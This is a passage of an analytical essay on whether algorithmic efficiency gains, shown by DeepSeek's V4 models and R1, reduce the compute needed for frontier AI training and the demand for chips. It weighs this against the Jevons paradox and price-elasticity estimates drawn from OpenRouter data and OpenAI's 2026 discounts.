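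V4 followed on 24 April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives the number of training tokens for both V4 versions, enough to estimate their pre-training compute with the usual rule of thumb.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute |
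|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

DeepSeek therefore tripled the training compute of its flagship model in 16 months. This increase is modest by industry standards. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of notable models grew 4.1 times a year, or more than sixfold over 16 months. Still, DeepSeek, which knew the efficiency techniques best, used them on a larger training run.

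The two versions of V4 also suggest where efficiency can substitute for size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Flash, at its highest reasoning setting, beat the previous best open model at mathematics and programming, although its training took less compute than V3's. On factual knowledge, which had been V3's weak point, V4-Flash was far behind V4-Pro. DeepSeek had expected this because models with more parameters retain more of their training data. V4-Pro led all earlier open models by 20 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions.

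Five months later DeepSeek produced a result that favors efficiency. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model uses 8 or 16 billion parameters per token, against V4-Pro's 49 billion, yet the two base models performed equally well in DeepSeek's own tests and had comparable world knowledge. Even at 16 billion, V4.1-Flash would have needed only about a third of V4-Pro's training compute if both trained on the same number of tokens, though a longer training run would reduce the saving. If DeepSeek was referring to active parameters when it explained the knowledge gap in V4, its explanation was too simple, because better data and design closed most of that gap within months.

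### Frontier models that needed less compute than expected

Better evidence for efficiency came from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 OpenAI paper that helped make scaling laws famous. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress was the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, Kaplan also thought a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any single training run above that figure.

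This seriously weakens the idea that each generation of models needs a much larger training run. But it does not bring frontier training compute down to V3's level, since 10²⁶ FLOP is 30 times what V3 used. The word "most" also allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov noted that Kaplan's figures leave room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, and guessed that one of them took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

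Ho and colleagues' figures support the same conclusion as Kaplan's, though less strongly. The leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year on their scale, and better algorithms alone would have supplied about 0.3 of that. To get the whole gain from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply its compute by 26 every year.

Kaplan also published Anthropic's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. It fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 in June 2024, where it stayed for three models in a row. By late 2026 it had reached 0.237 for the best released model and 0.225 for an unreleased one. The change at OpenAI was even sharper. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than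 between 2022 and 2025. So Li had some reason to suspect in early 2025 that gains from pre-training were slowing, but they later picked up. These figures don't isolate the effect of compute, because the companies also changed their data and algorithms.

A model can also improve without a lower pre-training loss. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost identical pre-training loss, 0.904 on OpenAI's own code, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1. Reinforcement learning had improved o1 more than better pre-training improved GPT-4.5. This weakens the case for only making pre-training runs bigger, but reinforcement learning also uses compute. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and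 reinforcement learning.

### Whether better algorithms depend on compute

Step 3 treats algorithms and compute as substitutes, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest past algorithmic gains worked only in combination with more compute. They started from an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to reproduce that gain by removing improvements from small models one at a time. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than 2x. Restoring them together, along with the switch from the older LSTM network to the transformer used in modern language models, raised it by only 7.9x. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7x.

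The missing gains appeared when they compared models of different sizes. To reach a fairly high level of error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a lower level of error, which takes more compute, it needed 29 times as much. They extrapolated that the ratio would be 352 at 2023 levels of compute. The transformer had a larger *b* in the scaling law, so it made the curve steeper instead of just moving it. A better balance between model size and data also became more valuable with scale. Together, these two changes accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured logarithmically.

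An improvement of this kind makes additional compute more valuable. It also helps rich laboratories more than poor ones, which counts against Chen's hope that efficiency would let latecomers break the hold of those with the most chips. But the evidence is seriously limited, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number V3 uses for a single token, and the study covers nothing after 2023. Its figure for mixture-of-experts models, a constant 2x, comes from the literature and looks low beside V3's advantage over Llama. The gain from a mixture of experts may grow with scale, but Gundlach and colleagues did not test this. Ho and colleagues could not test it either, and assumed that progress is equally fast at every scale.

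Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many improvements depend on scale but doubts that this matters much from one year to the next. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so the measured gain is about 3.3x. Had the company tested the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, it would have measured 2.5x, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the extra compute. The effect of scale took a decade of compute growth to reach 352-fold, so a threefold increase adds little. This is plausible, but only the companies have the data to check it, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

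Finding better algorithms also takes compute for experiments, as it did for V3. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. The exponents are rough, but with them, a laboratory that kept all its researchers and lost half its compute for experiments would progress about 27% more slowly.

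## Whether efficiency reduces the demand for compute

Step 4 of the argument is that the world will need fewer chips if a model can answer a question with a tenth of them. The usual reply comes from *The Coal Question* (1865), in which the English economist William Stanley Jevons addressed the fear that Britain would exhaust its coal. Optimists expected better steam engines to save fuel. Jevons called this "wholly a confusion of ideas", in a passage quoted by Monthly Review, and wrote that more economical use generally raises consumption.

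### Who cited Jevons, and why

Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025), a column written for the engineering magazine *IEEE Micro*, explains how efficiency can increase demand. A better coal-burning engine lowers the cost of turning a wheel, so factories find more uses for it. The extra use offsets some of the coal saved. If it burns more coal than the better engine saves, total consumption rises, which is the Jevons paradox. This doesn't always happen. American farming became far more productive in the twentieth century, but people didn't eat proportionally more, and the share of Americans working on farms fell from about 40% to less than 2%.

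Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied the idea to DeepSeek on 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote, predicting that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*. But the use of AI can grow while the demand for compute falls. If each use needs a tenth of the compute, a fivefold increase in use would still halve the demand for chips.

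Nadella also had a stake in the answer, since Microsoft had invested tens of billions of dollars in data centres. *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025), from the Kent Clark Center, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, calls the paradox a comforting story for big technology companies and questions whether demand will grow enough. It adds that DeepSeek made the AI market look more competitive. Companies could therefore buy more chips but earn less from them.

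Anjney Midha, a partner at the investment firm a16z and a board member of the French AI company Mistral, also expected demand for compute to surge. Jiang quotes him as saying that when chips produce ten times as much, companies will do more with the same resources. But taken literally, his statement means that demand for chips stays level.

The Chinese magazine Xinmin Weekly made Jevons's argument in the same issue that carried Chen's attack on brute force. According to the magazine, the efficiency of British steam engines tripled while coal consumption rose tenfold, and R1 cut the cost of running a model by 97% while global demand for compute grew exponentially. It gave no figure for that growth. After a 97% cut, use has to grow more than 33-fold for total compute to rise.

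### The exact condition

The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity demanded rises when the price falls by one per cent. Let *c* be the compute needed for one unit of use, such as answering a question, and suppose that the price is proportional to *c*. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, use is proportional to *c*^(−*e*). Total compute is *c* multiplied by use, so it is proportional to

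*c*^(1 − *e*)

The table shows what happens when a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts *c* to a tenth.

| Elasticity | Use | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

The paradox therefore requires an elasticity above 1, which isn't guaranteed. Xinmin Weekly's coal figures would imply an elasticity of about 3.1 if cheaper steam power had caused all the growth, but Britain was also industrialising and its population was growing. Inferring the elasticity of demand for AI from the growth in its use has the same problem.

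The formula also holds only if sellers pass on the whole saving and compute is their only cost. If compute makes up half the price, a tenfold efficiency gain lowers the price by only 45%. At an elasticity of 1.5, use would rise to about 2.4 times its previous level, and total compute would fall to about a quarter of what it was. If a seller keeps the saving as profit, the price stays the same and customers have no new reason to use more.

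Training has a separate rebound, which depends on what laboratories do when a training run gets cheaper. A laboratory that always spends its full budget trains a better model on the same chips, so its demand for compute doesn't change. Demand rises only if the better results lead the laboratory or its investors to increase the budget. Patel and colleagues expected such increases, citing Amodei's view that capable models are worth so much that companies quickly reinvest any savings in larger ones. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took three times the training compute of V3, which fits that expectation.

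### Chip orders and spending after R1

In China, demand for chips rose within weeks. Reuters' *Nvidia's H20 chip orders jump as Chinese firms adopt DeepSeek's AI models*, from 25 February 2025, cites six people familiar with the matter and reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had "significantly increased" their H20 orders. H20 sales were already large in 2024, at about a million chips worth $12 billion, according to eWeek. Xinmin Weekly reported a similar rush for the L20, another Nvidia chip. An Nvidia agent told the magazine that two Chinese technology companies had made emergency purchases in the week after the Spring Festival to run DeepSeek's models. A year earlier, customers had hesitated and compared prices.

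By March, the server maker H3C was warning customers that its stock of H20s was almost gone, according to Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*. Supply was part of the problem, since H3C cited "significant uncertainties" in the international supply chain. Buyers who feared tighter American export rules also had a reason to order early, whatever they thought of DeepSeek.

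Use of existing computing centres in China also rose sharply after DeepSeek's release, according to an industry insider cited by China Electronics News, who said many of them had stood empty in 2024. A senior executive at Inspur, which sells servers, told the paper that demand for inference was rapidly overtaking demand for training. But a forecast in the same article shows a more gradual change, with inference already at 65% of the Chinese market in 2024 and rising to 73% by 2028.

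The article also reports that staff at the state-owned operator China Unicom thought training clusters of 10,000 chips could no longer keep up with the pace of model development, and that China might need three to five clusters of 100,000. Inference can be spread over many smaller sites, so it creates demand for chips without requiring giant clusters.

These reports refute the prediction of an immediate slump, but they are weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox. R1 was a capable reasoning model that anyone could download, and the leading American models were unavailable in China. Chinese companies may have bought chips because they could finally run such a model, and might have bought them even if it had cost more to run.

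*DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) found that use of R1 and V3 through other companies' servers had risen nearly 20-fold by July 2025, while visits to DeepSeek's own website had fallen. DeepSeek kept its price low partly by serving many users at once on each chip, which costs less per person but made them wait many seconds for an answer. This let it reserve most of its scarce chips for research. Although DeepSeek was the company best known for efficiency, it couldn't quickly serve everyone who wanted its model. Anthropic was short of chips as well, and the output speed of Claude 4 Sonnet had dropped by 40% since launch.

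American technology companies planned to spend more, too. Jiang put the combined 2025 spending plans of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta at over $320 billion, against $246 billion in 2024, a rise of at least 30%. Xinmin Weekly gives some of the parts:

- Amazon planned $100–105 billion.
- Microsoft planned $80 billion for its 2025 fiscal year.
- Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned $75 billion, up 42%.
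- Meta raised its budget by 66%.

The companies announced or confirmed these plans within weeks of R1's release, too soon to have seen how customers would respond to cheaper AI. Microsoft's fiscal year had begun in July 2024, before V3 existed. The plans show that four large buyers didn't accept step 4, but they don't show that efficiency had increased their demand.

Shortages continued after 2025. After the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, Liu reported in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia H200 Chips* that the purchases would relieve a shortage caused by soaring demand. *There's not enough AI*, an investor's essay from 2026, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that cloud GPUs were sold out, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as calling the demand his company already had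 for 2028 "striking". Both men sell computing power, but the demand they describe is hard to reconcile with the forecast that hoarded chips would become sunk costs overnight.

### How strongly buyers respond to price

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful estimate of the elasticity, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Simply comparing prices and sales makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are, because better models both cost more and sell more. This comparison gave an elasticity of only 0.55.

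Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at open models that several companies host at different prices. The model is identical, so its quality can't explain why one host sells more than another. This comparison gave an elasticity of 1.08. Their preferred estimate, 1.11, also controls for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity.

At an elasticity of 1.11, a tenfold efficiency gain would raise total compute by about 29%. But the estimate is uncertain, and the plausible range runs from about 0.7, which would halve total compute, to about 1.5, which would more than triple it. The estimate also overstates how much total demand responds to price, because a host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts, and those customers add nothing to total demand. OpenRouter's software also steers some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. Demirer and colleagues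 concluded that the market-wide elasticity was substantially smaller, and that their results went against the Jevons paradox in the short run.

Demirer and colleagues left the long run open, since companies may take months or years to build products around cheaper AI. Total spending gives some indication, because it rises and falls with the amount of compute used if price equals the cost of compute. They cite an estimate that businesses' spending on access to models grew from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. This growth is consistent with the Jevons paradox, though better models could also have caused it.

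OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026 came close to an experiment on how price affects use. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that two new OpenAI models, the small Luna and the mid-range Terra, were discounted to half price on 27 July. Three days later OpenAI also cut its list prices, bringing the total discount to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. During the programme, which ended on 14 August, daily use of Luna averaged 13.8 times its earlier level and use of Terra 5.6 times. Use of Sol, the top model, which stayed at full price, rose only 1.1-fold.

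These figures correspond to elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra, but they support Jevons less strongly than they appear to. About three quarters of the market share that the two models gained came from other companies' models, and the rest came from other OpenAI models. OpenAI's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 7.1% to 12.4% while its volume nearly doubled, so total volume on the platform grew by at most about 15%. The prices of both models doubled when the half-price offer ended, yet their combined daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the offer. The models had launched only on 9 July, and developers were evidently still adopting them for reasons other than price.

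The episode also shows that prices don't depend only on compute. OpenAI attributed its list-price cuts to more efficient serving, while Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that cheap Chinese models had put pressure on the company. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* quantifies two gains, a 20% cut in serving costs from one set of improvements and an increase of more than 15% in token-generation efficiency from another. Even together, these fall well short of the 80% cut in Luna's price. In the same post, OpenAI called for "more compute and more productive compute".

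Elasticities measured in tokens also don't account for buyers switching to better models when old ones become cheap. A customer who switches to a larger model can use more compute without sending more requests. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-level performance had fallen about a thousandfold in two years, while the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant. Customers moved to better models. The median token came from a model scoring 0.30 on the study's capability index in January 2025 and 0.44 by the end of the year.

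### Other reasons for the spending

Patel and colleagues called the Jevons paradox "overhyped", but closer to reality than the idea that DeepSeek had made more compute unnecessary. They noted that DeepSeek's models had already affected the rental prices of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips by the end of January 2025. Their judgment still seems fair. Demand for chips clearly rose after R1, but it is much less clear that efficiency was the reason.

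Better models could also explain the growth in demand. *There's not enough AI* notes that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and that Google's flagship Gemini model went from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. If sales grow while prices rise, the growth can't be a response to falling prices, so customers must want the product more than before. a16z's *Jevons or Bust* found that tokens were getting cheaper and paid use was rising, but concluded that it was "a little hard to tell" whether price had been holding demand back. Companies may also have bought chips because their rivals were doing so. Jiang reported that clusters of 100,000 chips were becoming standard, and a company that expects a rival to build one may not want to wait to find out whether it needs one too.

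Some of the spending may be a mistake. The Kent Clark Center pointed out in 2025 that the share prices of the big technology companies rested on optimistic assumptions about future uses of AI, and on those companies earning near-monopoly profits from it. If the profits don't come, companies could cut their chip orders sharply, and demand would fall as described in step 4, but for a different reason.

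Rising demand for chips also doesn't prove that compute makes models better. A company with a popular model needs more hardware as it gains users, whether the model is good because of a huge training run or a clever design. Nvidia could therefore sell more chips even if Chen is right that algorithms decide which model is best.
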